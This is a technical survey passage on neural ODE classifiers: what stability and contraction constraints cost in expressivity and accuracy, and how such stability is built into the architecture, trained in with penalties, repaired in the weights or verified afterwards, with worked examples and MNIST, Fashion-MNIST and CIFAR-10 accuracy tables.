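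A fair comparison would need more than one model. An unconstrained neural ODE usually has a positive global rate, which puts the contraction certificate at a disadvantage, while a model built to contract in the maximum norm suits both methods. It would also need to report each model's accuracy on clean inputs, since a tight certificate is of little use if the constraint that made it possible also made the classifier inaccurate.

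## What stability constraints cost in expressivity and accuracy

Stability constraints usually make a neural ODE less accurate. On clean MNIST images, for instance, the contractive Hamiltonian models were five to eight percentage points less accurate than residual networks. Such a loss can come from the limited range of maps that a stable flow can represent, from the contracting flow shrinking the scores, and from training a network of limited size. A designer can often avoid the loss from shrunken scores, while the other losses depend on the horizon, the extra dimensions and the data.

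### Invertible maps and single equilibria

Some limits apply to every neural ODE, stable or not. Trajectories never cross, so the flow map is invertible, and on a line it preserves order. A model with a one-dimensional state and a linear output layer can therefore split the line at only one point. Whatever its weights, it misclassifies some inputs when one class is the numbers between −1 and 1 and the other is the rest of the interval from −2 to 2. Likewise, a model with a two-dimensional state and a linear output layer cannot fully separate a disc from a ring around it.

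One extra coordinate removes the problem. Start at (x, 0) and let

dx/dt = 0, dz/dt = x².

At T = 1 the second coordinate equals x², and the output layer separates the classes at z = 1. Without stability constraints, few other limits on expressivity remain. *Autonomous-Flow-Based Generation* (2025) proves that chains of ReLU neural ODEs can approximate any chain of sufficiently smooth flows.

Contraction also limits a time-independent vector field to at most one equilibrium, a property that equilibrium networks rely on. Relaxing the requirement to non-expansive dynamics in the Euclidean norm allows many equilibria, but they must form a convex set. Suppose such a flow has equilibria p and q, and let m be a point on the segment between them. The trajectory from m can never be further from p or from q than m is. Only m itself satisfies both conditions, so m is an equilibrium too. The flow therefore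 cannot have separate attracting equilibria with a boundary between their basins. A model with a separate attracting equilibrium for each class, like SODEF, has to push neighbouring states apart somewhere between the classes.

A single equilibrium becomes an obstacle only when the model runs long enough to bring all states very close together. Under dx/dt = −x every state converges to 0, but at T = 1 all distances have shrunk by the same factor, 0.37, so the classes are as easy to tell apart as before. If the vector field has Lipschitz constant L, applying Grönwall's estimate backwards in time shows that the distance between two states at time T is at least e^(−LT) times their initial distance. Equilibrium networks run long enough for this factor to become tiny, but they avoid the problem because their equilibrium depends on the input.

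Other restrictions depend on the norm and the model's purpose. Contraction in a weighted maximum or sum norm excludes fast rotation in the plane because of the eigenvalue cone described earlier. For a system that converges to one equilibrium, a stability constraint need not reduce expressivity or accuracy. Harting and colleagues proved that their constrained model can approximate such systems arbitrarily closely.

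### Rescaling hides or reveals contraction

Take any neural ODE dx/dt = f(x, t) whose Jacobian has a logarithmic norm of at most c, where c may be positive. Choose a number a larger than c and follow y(t) = e^(−at)·x(t) instead of x(t). By the product rule,

dy/dt = −ay + e^(−at)·f(e^(at)·y, t).

The Jacobian of this new vector field is the old Jacobian minus aI, so its logarithmic norm is at most c − a. This is negative, so the new model contracts. Its final state is e^(−aT)·x(T), and if the designer also multiplies the output weights by e^(aT), every score stays the same.

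Every neural ODE classifier therefore has a contracting twin that makes identical predictions, at any contraction rate one cares to name. The twin's vector field generally depends on time even if the original's did not, so the single-equilibrium limit doesn't apply to it. Its certificate is no better either, because the product of the three Lipschitz factors is

L_in × e^((c−a)T) × e^(aT)·L_out = L_in × e^(cT) × L_out.

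In the example with dz/dt = x², the Euclidean logarithmic norm is |x|, which is at most 2, so the twin with a = 3 contracts at rate 1. At T = 1 the twin's second coordinate is 0.05x² and the class boundary has moved from 1 to 0.05, but output weights 20 times as large restore the original scores. The flow and output layer together have a Lipschitz bound of e², about 7.4, in both versions. A contraction rate without the norms of the surrounding layers therefore does not measure robustness or lost capacity.

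Rescaling cannot change how unevenly a flow contracts. In the earlier example, the coordinate that carried the class contracted at rate 5 and the other at rate 1, so by T = 1 the first had shrunk 55 times more than the second. Adding or removing the same amount of decay in both directions does not change that ratio.

Large rates also cause practical problems. The enlarged output layer multiplies the solver's error, so with a = 10 and T = 1 an error of 0.00001 in the final state becomes 0.22 in the scores. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, works against the enlargement.

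Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is sensitive to the scale of the scores. Suppose the whole model has Lipschitz constant 1 and two inputs of different classes are a distance of 2 apart. Their margins can then add up to at most 2√2. If each has a margin of √2, or about 1.41, the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.80. Cross-entropy still penalizes these inputs although the model classifies them correctly. Multiplying all scores by 10 before the softmax raises this limit to nearly 1 without changing any prediction or certified radius. An apparent lack of capacity can therefore result from a badly chosen scale.

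### The limit set by the data

One limit holds for every classifier, with or without constraints. Let x and x′ be inputs of different classes that the model classifies correctly, with certified radii r and r′. If r + r′ were larger than the distance between them, some point on the segment from x to x′ would lie inside both balls, and the model would have to assign it two classes. Hence

r + r′ ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

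If a model correctly classifies two inputs from different classes, the smaller of their certified radii is at most half the distance between them. The model may give one input a larger radius and the other a smaller one, but it can certify all inputs out to ε only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart. Celledoni and colleagues assume this separation when they define robustness.

For two classes, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can reach this limit everywhere at once. Let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be the distances from x to the nearest example of class 1 and of class 2, and define

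g(x) = (d₂(x) − d₁(x))/2,

with a positive value meaning class 1. Each distance changes by at most as much as x moves, so g does too. At an example of class 1, d₁ is zero and g is half the distance to the nearest example of class 2. The sign of g cannot change until the input has moved that far. Every example therefore has a certified radius of half its distance to the other class, and g classifies all of them correctly.

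Measuring the distance to the decision boundary directly would give an even larger certificate at some points. Brau and colleagues explain that this distance is the largest possible certificate, and that a score with Lipschitz constant 1 underestimates it wherever the score changes more slowly than the constant allows. They describe "signed distance classifiers", whose score has a slope of exactly 1, so the certificate equals the size of the smallest successful attack.

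The function g is a nearest-neighbour classifier because it compares the distances to the nearest example of each class, and nearest neighbours in pixel space do poorly on new photographs. The construction proves that a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not force errors on a given set of distinct examples, but it does not show that a model can generalise to new images while keeping large radii.

### What constrained networks can approximate

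A network can use g, or a better function, only if its architecture can represent something close to it. In approximation theory, a family of networks is a universal approximator if it can come arbitrarily close to every function of a given kind on a bounded region.

In *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, De Marinis, Murari and colleagues study models with a linear input layer A₁, the flow of dx/dt = σ(Ax + b) up to time T = 1, and a linear output layer A₂. The state can have any dimension, and the slopes of σ lie between α and 1 for some α > 0. Without constraints, these models can approximate every continuous function.

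Neural ODEs remain universal approximators if only the flow map's Lipschitz constant is limited. For example, let σ(s) = max{s, αs} with α = 0.1. Over one unit of time, the one-dimensional equation dx/dt = −σ(x + λ) multiplies the distance from −λ by 0.37 above that point and by 0.90 below it. The flow map is therefore contractive and piecewise linear with one bend, so it can serve as an activation function. Placing a state with many such coordinates between two unrestricted linear layers gives an ordinary network with one hidden layer. By a 1993 theorem, such networks are universal whenever the activation is not a polynomial.

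The models also remain universal when the norms of A₁ and A₂ are fixed and the flow is unconstrained. The proof reverses the rescaling argument. It adds a phase dx/dt = x before the original flow and another after it to magnify the signal, since the weights may no longer do so. Where the original weights shrank the signal, the phases must shrink it too. De Marinis and colleagues call this a theoretical device, since nobody knows in advance how long the phases must be.

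With both limits, the models cannot be universal approximators. For example, a model with Lipschitz constant 5 cannot closely approximate f(x) = 10x on [−1, 1]. The target rises by 20 over that interval and the model by at most 10, so the model's error is at least 5 at one of the endpoints.

For a network φ that already approximates a target f within ε, the paper also bounds the damage from making it more stable. Let Δ be the smallest weight change that lowers the largest logarithmic norm to a chosen value δ. With the other layers unchanged, the new network's error is at most

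C·‖Δ‖·(e^δ − 1)/δ + ε,

where C is the largest norm that the state reaches under the original weights, and the fraction equals 1 at δ = 0. This bound can be very loose. Since the activation slopes are at most 1, ‖Δ‖ is at least the reduction in the logarithmic norm. For an MNIST classifier with a logarithmic norm of about 4.65, reducing it to zero gives an error bound of at least 4.65·C. A network that returned the same scores for every image would be within C of the original. The matching lower bound holds only at inputs where the weight change keeps pushing the two trajectories further apart, and further training of the other layers can reduce the error below it.

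These results concern all continuous functions. For robustness, the more useful question is whether networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove that they can for functions with a single output, using Euler steps of the non-expansive gradient layers,

x → x − τ·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2.

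One step can sort two numbers. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, the step sends (1, 3) to (3, 1) and leaves (3, 1) where it is, so the larger number always ends up first. Every piecewise affine function can be written as a maximum of minimums of affine functions, and if the function has Lipschitz constant 1, each piece has a slope of at most 1. The input layer computes all the pieces, and sorting steps then take the minimums and the maximum. Piecewise affine functions of this kind can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1.

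The sorting step is not a flow map, because it sends two different states to the same place. The exact flow of the same vector field moves (1, 3) towards (2, 2) but never reaches it. The Euler step overshoots (2, 2) and lands on (3, 1), because it uses the longest step that still guarantees non-expansiveness. The proof therefore covers the discrete network but not the exact ODE, and discretisation adds expressive power here.

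The input layer, often called the lifting layer because it raises the dimension, can make the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants larger than the network's own constant. For example, a network can compute |x| by mapping x to (x, −x) in the input layer, sorting the pair in descending order, and reading the first entry in the output layer. This network has Lipschitz constant 1, but its input layer has norm √2, so the product is 41% too large. With n pieces instead of two, the factor can reach √n. Murari and colleagues leave the norm of the input layer free in their first theorem and note that the common practice of fixing it at 1 may not give a universal family.

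Their second theorem avoids the problem. The network keeps a copy of the d-dimensional input in its state, together with three extra numbers, and computes the affine pieces one at a time. Norm limits on the linear maps between steps ensure that the copy and each extra number are 1-Lipschitz functions of the input. The maximum or minimum of two such numbers is also 1-Lipschitz. A width of d + 3 is enough, though the depth is unlimited, and every network in the family is provably 1-Lipschitz.

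For two classes, such a network can approximate g, so its certified radii can get arbitrarily close to half the distance between the classes. This is harder to achieve with more than two classes. Murari and colleagues extend the first theorem to functions with several outputs, but the approximating networks are no longer guaranteed to have Lipschitz constant 1.

Extra dimensions can also free a model from the limits of a conservative flow. Celledoni and colleagues take an arbitrary vector field f and give it the energy H(z, p) = pᵀf(z), where p is a momentum with as many coordinates as z. Hamilton's equations then read

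dz/dt = f(z), dp/dt = −(∂f/∂z)ᵀp.

If the input layer sets the momentum p to zero, p stays zero and z follows the original equation exactly. For dz/dt = −5z, the momentum obeys dp/dt = 5p. The full flow map stretches differences in p as much as it shrinks differences in z, since every Hamiltonian flow must balance stretching and shrinking. But inputs differ only in z, so the differences between them are never stretched. A certificate that uses the Lipschitz constant of the full flow map is therefore looser than necessary, because it includes perturbations in p that no input can cause.

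### Measured accuracy

De Marinis and colleagues show how accuracy on MNIST changes as the limit on the logarithmic norm tightens. They make the smallest weight change that reduces a trained model's logarithmic norm to a chosen value, freeze the flow, and retrain the other layers with their norms fixed. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under single-step FGSM attacks of three sizes.

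| Limit on the logarithmic norm | Clean | FGSM 0.04 | FGSM 0.08 | FGSM 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (about 4.65) | 97.67 | 74.70 | 28.72 | 6.20 |
| 1 | 97.65 | 85.79 | 46.16 | 15.35 |
| 0 | 96.83 | 90.07 | 71.57 | 38.40 |
| −0.4 | 95.71 | 88.94 | 73.15 | 45.82 |
| −1 | 93.14 | 84.66 | 67.78 | 41.15 |
| −2 | 90.29 | 80.98 | 64.91 | 41.83 |

Making the flow non-expansive lowers clean accuracy by less than a point and more than doubles accuracy at 0.08. Tightening the limit from −0.4 to −2 lowers accuracy in every column. The tighter Lipschitz constant cannot by itself explain that decline, because dividing the non-expansive model's scores by e² would give a Lipschitz bound as small as the last row's and keep clean accuracy at 96.83%. The extra drop of 6.5 points in clean accuracy must come from the form of the vector field, which is a single layer run for a fixed time, or from the training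 procedure. A loss function that is sensitive to the scale of the scores may contribute.

The evidence on CIFAR-10 is thinner because Celledoni and colleagues plot their constrained networks' accuracy under attack but give no figures for clean accuracy. Their architecture, which alternates expanding and contracting layers, reached close to 90% when trained with cross-entropy and no weight constraints. They trained the constrained versions with a hinge loss, which is zero once an image's margin reaches a target. Higher targets made the networks more robust, but targets that were too high could lower accuracy. The unconstrained baseline was also about twice as large as the constrained networks.

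Purohit compared networks with roughly equal parameter counts on clean CIFAR-10 images. A small residual network reached 91.12% accuracy, an ordinary neural ODE 82.70%, and a neural ODE with orthogonal convolutions, whose flow may still expand distances, 85.69%. Replacing layers with a differential equation lowered accuracy by more than eight points, and the orthogonality constraint recovered about three of them. These results come from a single preprint, so the gaps may not hold elsewhere, but a constraint can evidently make training easier. Winston and Kolter's monotone equilibrium networks, which beat unconstrained neural ODEs of the same size, also support this.

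Clean accuracy does not capture the full effect of a stability constraint, since an accurate model can still have tiny certified radii. At a small Euclidean radius, the *FI-ODE* verifier certified only about half of the CIFAR-10 images that its model classified correctly. According to *LiST* (2026), a rigid Lipschitz constraint often prevents ordinary networks from producing the large margins needed for certification.

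Accuracy also depends on how the constraint is enforced. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) compares six ways of building layers with a known Lipschitz constant, on 121 problems judging by its test statistics. The methods differed significantly in accuracy, and the differences in certified accuracy were more pronounced at all four radii, from 36/255 to 1. The most accurate type, the "sandwich" layer, had an average rank of 2.0, compared with 3.8 for one of the weaker types. All six guarantee a Lipschitz bound, so a poor result with one of them is weak evidence against Lipschitz constraints in general.

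None of these experiments separates the effect of the constraint from the effects of the optimiser and model size. Celledoni and colleagues changed the loss function along with the constraint, and De Marinis and colleagues froze the flow before retraining the rest. A cleaner test would train one architecture at several sizes, with and without the constraint, tune the scale of the output scores for each model, and report accuracy on both training and new images. If the constrained model fits the training images only when it is much larger, the constraint reduces capacity. If it fits them at the same size but does worse on new images, the constraint hurts generalisation. If a different optimiser or rescaled output scores close the gap, the constrained architecture could already represent a good classifier.

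## Stability built in, trained in, or verified afterwards

Stability can be built into the formula for a neural ODE's vector field, encouraged by a penalty in the training loss, imposed by correcting the weights, or proved once the model is finished. All four approaches can use the same contraction inequality, but they differ in which states the guarantee covers, how freely the weights can vary, and how much computation the proof takes.

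### Vector fields that contract for any weights

The contractive Hamiltonian model and the structure theorem for the maximum norm both allow ordinary gradient descent, because every setting of the trained parameters gives a stable vector field. Such a construction is called a free parametrization. NodeREN, which Martinelli and colleagues published in 2023, applies the idea to a vector field whose hidden units can feed one another:

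dx/dt = Ax + Bw, with w = σ(Cx + Dw + b).

If D has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, the model can compute the hidden units w one after another. An external input can enter both equations without affecting contraction.

To see when this contracts, take two trajectories that differ by Δx, with hidden units that differ by Δw. The slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1, so each entry of Δw has the same sign as the change in its argument and is no larger. Multiplying these sign conditions by positive weights, the entries of a diagonal matrix Λ, and adding them to the rate of change of ΔxᵀPΔx gives a sufficient condition. The flow contracts at rate ρ in the norm √(xᵀPx) if the symmetric matrix H with the blocks

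H₁₁ = −PA − AᵀP − 2ρP, H₁₂ = −PB − CᵀΛ, H₂₂ = 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ

has only positive eigenvalues.

For given weights, one would have to search for suitable P and Λ. A free parametrization works backwards. It forms H = XXᵀ + εI from an arbitrary matrix X and a small ε > 0, so the eigenvalues are positive from the start, and then solves for the weights. The diagonal of H₂₂ gives Λ, and the entries below the diagonal give D. With any C, any positive definite P and any skew-symmetric R, the remaining weights are

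B = −P⁻¹(H₁₂ + CᵀΛ) and A = P⁻¹(R − H₁₁/2) − ρI.

For example, with one state and one hidden unit, let H have rows (2, −1.8) and (−1.8, 2), with P = 1, C = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5. Then Λ = 1, B = 0.9 and A = −1.5, and the model is dx/dt = −1.5x + 0.9σ(0.9x + b). The slope of the right-hand side is at most −1.5 + 0.81 = −0.69, so the model contracts slightly faster than the guaranteed rate ρ = 0.5.

The guarantee holds for every state and time horizon, and R can make the state rotate at any speed. But the guarantee is stated in the norm defined by P, and converting it to the Euclidean norm multiplies the bound by the square root of P's condition number. Fixing P = I avoids that factor but gives up some flexibility. The formulas also involve dense matrices, so each weight update takes on the order of n³ operations for n coordinates. Martinelli and colleagues tested NodeREN on nonlinear system identification,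 not on a classifier.

For the simpler vector field dx/dt = σ(Wx + b), *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* gives a construction that only changes the diagonal of W. Let the slopes of σ lie between κ₁ > 0 and κ₂, and let s_i be the sum of the absolute off-diagonal weights in row i and column i. The sufficient condition is

ρ + 2κ₁·W_ii + κ₂·s_i < 0 for every i.

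The condition comes from Gershgorin's theorem and makes −ρI − J − Jᵀ diagonally dominant at every state, whereas SODEF requires J to be diagonally dominant only on average. Setting W_ii slightly below −(ρ + κ₂s_i)/(2κ₁) satisfies the condition for any values of the other weights.

This can require a very large negative diagonal, because the condition uses the activation's smallest slope on the diagonal and its largest slope everywhere else. The paper's activation has slopes between 0.1 and 1. If a single-channel convolution gives each pixel's eight neighbours a weight of 0.1, s_i is at most 1.6. The weight on the pixel itself must then be below −18 for ρ = 2, and below −8 for even the slowest contraction.

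In the maximum norm, the same slope multiplies a whole row of the Jacobian, so the pairing cannot occur, and the flow contracts whenever the weight is below −0.8. A maximum-norm version of the condition would leave the weights much more freedom and would suit the usual attacks on images.

### Penalties during training

The experiments in that paper use penalties instead of a fixed diagonal. The more general of the two penalties computes the smallest eigenvalue of −ρI − J − Jᵀ at each state along the training trajectories and adds any shortfall below zero to the loss. If the shortfall is zero at a state, the flow also contracts in a neighbourhood of that state, whose size depends on how quickly the Jacobian changes.

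Jacobians take a lot of computation for images. Eight channels of 28 × 28 pixels make 6,272 coordinates, so each Jacobian has 39 million entries, though most are zero in a convolutional model. The second penalty avoids computing Jacobians by applying the diagonal condition to the convolution filters. The diagonal of W contains the centre weights of the filters that map each channel to itself, and sums of absolute filter weights bound the row and column sums. For eight channels and 3 × 3 filters, the penalty involves only 576 weights. If it reaches zero with some slack, the condition holds at every state, not just those in the training data.

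The table shows average test accuracy in per cent over ten training runs, with standard deviations, for an ordinary neural ODE and one trained with the filter penalty. The Gaussian noise has standard deviation 0.2, the pixel noise affects 30% of the pixels, and the PGD attack changes each pixel by up to 0.03.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | Black or white pixels | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
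| MNIST | Ordinary | 98 ± 0.3 | 45 ± 21 | 42 ± 8 | 36 ± 11 |
| MNIST | With penalty | 98 ± 0.1 | 79 ± 8 | 48 ± 8 | 66 ± 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 88 ± 0.1 | 47 ± 4 | 38 ± 5 | 11 ± 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | With penalty | 88 ± 0.2 | 72 ± 2 | 42 ± 5 | 26 ± 2 |

The largest gains are on MNIST, at 34 percentage points under noise and 30 under attack. Clean accuracy does not fall on either dataset, and the penalty makes results vary less between training runs. Against black or white pixels the gain is only four to six points, within one standard deviation. The attack is also small, less than a third of the 0.1 that Zeqiri and colleagues used on MNIST.

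To test for gradient masking, the researchers attacked the ordinary model and fed the perturbed images to the penalised one, which classified 89.3% of them correctly. Its accuracy was 64.9% when they attacked it directly with PGD. The direct attack was stronger, so this test showed no sign of masking. They did not run a gradient-free attack such as Square.

A penalty can also target the stretching itself. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent at a starting state x(0) is

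(1/T)·ln ‖∂x(T)/∂x(0)‖,

the average rate at which the most sensitive infinitesimal perturbation grows up to time T. It is never larger than the average of the logarithmic norm along the trajectory, and it can be much smaller. For the stable matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), the exponent at T = 1 is 1.3, while the Euclidean logarithmic norm is 4. A penalty on the exponent therefore does not punish growth that never happens. To compute it, one solves dM/dt = J(x(t), t)·M from M(0) = I alongside the state, or estimates the largest stretch with the power method.

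However, each exponent describes only one starting state. In dx/dt = x − x³ with T = 5, the exponent is −1.6 at a starting state of 0.5 and +1 at 0. If the training data lie around 0.5, the exponents there indicate strong contraction, even though the flow drives apart states on either side of 0. A low exponent at test inputs is therefore not a certificate. The penalty also favors flatness that can cause gradient masking, so a model trained this way should also be tested with gradient-free attacks.

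### Repairing the weights

One can compute how far a model is from contracting and correct its weights, instead of steering training with a penalty. Guglielmi and colleagues do this for dx/dt = σ(Ax + b). If the activation slopes lie between m and 1, the worst-case rate is the largest Euclidean logarithmic norm of DA over all diagonal matrices D with entries in that range. When A itself contracts, they look for m*, the lowest m for which this rate is at most zero. The flow is then non-expansive for every activation whose slopes stay between m* and 1.

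For the matrix with rows (−2, 1) and (2, −3), m* is about 0.20. The logarithmic norm of A alone is a poor guide to m*. The matrix with rows (−1, k) and (−k, −1) has logarithmic norm −1 for every k. Without rotation (k = 0), any positive slopes are allowed. With k = 10, no slope may fall below 0.82, which rules out a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1. As k grows, m* approaches 1, and in the limit only a linear activation is allowed.

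With 64 units there are 2⁶⁴ combinations of extreme slopes, too many to check, so Guglielmi and colleagues follow a gradient instead. If x is the unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of DA, and z = Ax, then raising the slope d_i changes that eigenvalue at the rate x_i·z_i. The algorithm raises the slopes for which this product is positive and lowers the others until each reaches m or 1. An outer Newton iteration then adjusts m, taking about five rounds on average. The method extends to vector fields with several layers, each with its own matrix of slopes.

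Such a search can stop at a local maximum. Guglielmi and colleagues give an example with three units and m = 0.2 that has three local maxima, with logarithmic norms of 1.14, 0.88 and 0.82. If the search ended at the lowest, the computed stretch at T = 1 would be 2.3 instead of 3.1, and a certified radius based on it would be too large. The method therefore estimates the worst case from below, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound. A simple one is

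μ₂(DA) ≤ ((1 + m)/2)·μ₂(A) + ((1 − m)/2)·‖A‖,

which follows from splitting D into its midpoint value times the identity and a remainder. In the example this gives 1.76, or a stretch of at most 5.8. This bound is safe but loose.

To repair a model, they subtract a small multiple of the identity from A until m* is no higher than the lowest slope of the activation, which is 0.1 in their MNIST experiment. They do this after initialisation and after every gradient step, so the other weights can adapt. The classifier maps 784 pixels to 64 coordinates, runs the ODE to T = 1 and applies a linear output layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and under single-step FGSM attacks of three sizes.

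| Model | Clean | FGSM 0.02 | FGSM 0.04 | FGSM 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural ODE | 97.07 | 89.27 | 65.59 | 34.30 |
| Repaired during training | 96.84 | 91.88 | 80.49 | 57.69 |
| SODEF | 97.07 | 89.32 | 67.21 | 38.93 |
| Gradient layer, −Aᵀσ(Ax + b) | 93.21 | 81.96 | 63.81 | 35.65 |

The repair lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raises accuracy under the largest attack by 23 points. The gradient layer is non-expansive (its flow map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1) for any weights, and the repaired flow is too if the search found the true worst case. Yet their accuracy under the largest attack differs by 22 points, so the flow's Lipschitz constant alone does not explain the result. Neither design limits the input layer, which can enlarge a perturbation before the ODE begins.

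Subtracting a multiple of the identity changes the dynamics in every direction of the state space, even if the flow expands in only one. Suppose the activation is the identity and the symmetric part of a 64 × 64 matrix A has one eigenvalue of 1 and 63 of −1. Subtracting I from A makes the flow non-expansive, and the change has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of 8. Subtracting xxᵀ instead, where x is a unit eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1, also makes the flow non-expansive, with a change of norm 1.

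With a real activation, the worst slopes shift whenever the weights change, so finding the smallest correction is a nested optimisation problem. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* solves the problem in this form. De Marinis and colleagues made such corrections in the MNIST experiment of the previous section. With the logarithmic norm limited to zero, they gained 15 points under FGSM at 0.04, and the identity shift gains about as much. The two experiments treat the surrounding layers differently, so we can't use them to rank the methods, but the results don't suggest that the smaller correction is much better.

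### Checking a finished model

A proof about a finished model leaves the weights alone, so it costs no accuracy. It has to find a norm in which the trained flow contracts, and the most suitable norm may change from one state to another. A contraction metric allows for this. It assigns a positive definite matrix M(x) to every state and gives a small displacement δ the length √(δᵀM(x)δ). The flow contracts at rate λ in a region if the matrix

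dM/dt + JᵀM + MJ + 2λM

has no positive eigenvalue at any state there, where dM/dt is the rate of change of M along the trajectory. If the eigenvalues of M lie between a and b, the distance between two trajectories is at most √(b/a)·e^(−λt) times its initial value. This requires that the region be convex and that no trajectory leave it, or at least that the flow keep the path between the two states inside.

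*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) trains M on sampled states, then checks the inequality over the whole region. It adds any states where the check fails to the training data and repeats the cycle. One version of the check uses a grid and a Lipschitz bound L, as *FI-ODE* did on a boundary. The largest eigenvalue must be below −L·τ at every grid point, where τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point.

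A metric can satisfy the inequality everywhere and still fail the check. Training requires a margin ε at the sampled states, and once all of them satisfy it, the loss is zero and the metric stops changing. If ε is smaller than L·τ, the check may then keep rejecting that metric. On a grid of 121 × 121 points, this happened in 19 of 20 runs. Raising ε to match the check made the Lipschitz bound grow faster than the margin, and all 20 runs diverged. With 2,001 points per side, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

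The table lists results for five test cases, each with 20 training runs. In the last two rows, the check splits the region into boxes and bounds the matrix on each with interval arithmetic.

| System | States | Region, per coordinate | Metric | Runs certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 2 | −2 to 2 | Polynomial | 19 |
| Polynomial | 2 | −2 to 2 | Network with 6 hidden units | 13 |
| Damped pendulum | 2 | −1 to 1 | Polynomial | 19 |
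| Polynomial | 3 | −1 to 1 | Polynomial | 11 |
| Two-machine power system | 2 | −0.25 to 0.25 | Network with 6 hidden units | 20 |

For the power system, no run succeeded on a region twice as wide. Allowing eight times as many boxes certified two of the 20 metrics from the main training method there, so the original box limit had caused a few valid metrics to fail. The network metric on the polynomial system needed a grid of 64 million points. Preciado estimates that a uniform grid would need about 250,000 points for two states, 2.4 × 10¹¹ for four and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ for six, if the ratio of margin to Lipschitz bound stayed the same. Boxes that adapt to the function need less computation. For one fixed metric, a check with 121 boxes took 0.12 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for a grid. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the dimension.

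None of these systems is a classifier, and their certificates would be weak at a classifier's horizon. For the first system, one certified metric has a rate of 0.40 and √(b/a) = 7.7, so its bound allows distances to grow by a factor of 5.2 by T = 1 and falls below 1 only after T = 5.1. The Euclidean logarithmic norm gives a bound of 2.7 at T = 1 without training, and a constant diagonal metric with entries 12 and 1, which Preciado worked out by hand, gives 2.3. Distances actually grow by at most a factor of 1.06 by T = 1. Training for contraction alone does not limit √(b/a).

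For a neural ODE that imitates a physical system, one may want to know whether the real system contracts too. Preciado proves that it does if the verified margin η satisfies

η > μ₁·δ₀ + 2b·δ₁,

where δ₀ bounds the error in the velocity, δ₁ bounds the error in its Jacobian, and μ₁ bounds how fast M changes between states. In a test with a polynomial model fitted to 12 simulated trajectories, δ₀ and δ₁ were both about 0.0005. They used up 95% of a margin of 0.005, mostly through the Jacobian term. Preciado could compute these bounds only because the true equation was known. With real data, a small fitting error at the measured states does not bound δ₁.

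Other tools could do the same kind of check. Fitzsimmons and Liu, whose power system Preciado borrows, verify learned metrics with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. α,β-CROWN extends the CROWN bounds used in *FI-ODE* by splitting the region wherever the bounds are inconclusive, and it can process tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a GPU. It also bounds Jacobians by adding the derivative calculation to the network.

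Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how to state contraction in a form this verifier accepts. Their setting is a controlled system that moves in discrete steps, x → g(x). Instead of a matrix inequality, they compare each state x with a nearby state x + δ and require

(g(x + δ) − g(x))ᵀ·M(g(x))·(g(x + δ) − g(x)) < ρ²·δᵀM(x)δ

for some ρ < 1. The condition uses no derivatives of g, so it also covers ReLU networks. Both sides are zero at δ = 0, so in practice the verifier needs a tolerance there, like the one Li and colleagues use around the equilibrium when they check a Lyapunov function. They must first prove that no trajectory leaves the region, which they do with a sublevel set of such a function.

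The discrete form would suit a neural ODE with a fixed-step solver, because one solver step is a map g, and the proof would then cover the deployed computation. But the verifier has to search over x and δ together, which would double the dimension of the region from 64 to 128 for a model the size of the MNIST classifier of Guglielmi and colleagues.

Verification can also be part of training. Preciado reports that Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov train a neural controller and a contraction metric together, using differentiable bounds from the same family as CROWN's and interval checks on the matrix inequality. Davydov's own version adds the verifier's bounds to the loss. Both methods are for controlled systems, but they are closer to the classifier problem than Preciado's experiments, which fix the vector field and vary only the metric. Training a controller changes the dynamics being certified,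 as does training a neural ODE classifier. Classifier training could therefore favour vector fields whose contraction is easy to prove, much as Zeqiri and colleagues trained against their verifier's worst-case bounds. It would also have to limit √(b/a) and the constants of the surrounding layers, which a contraction metric for the ODE does not cover.
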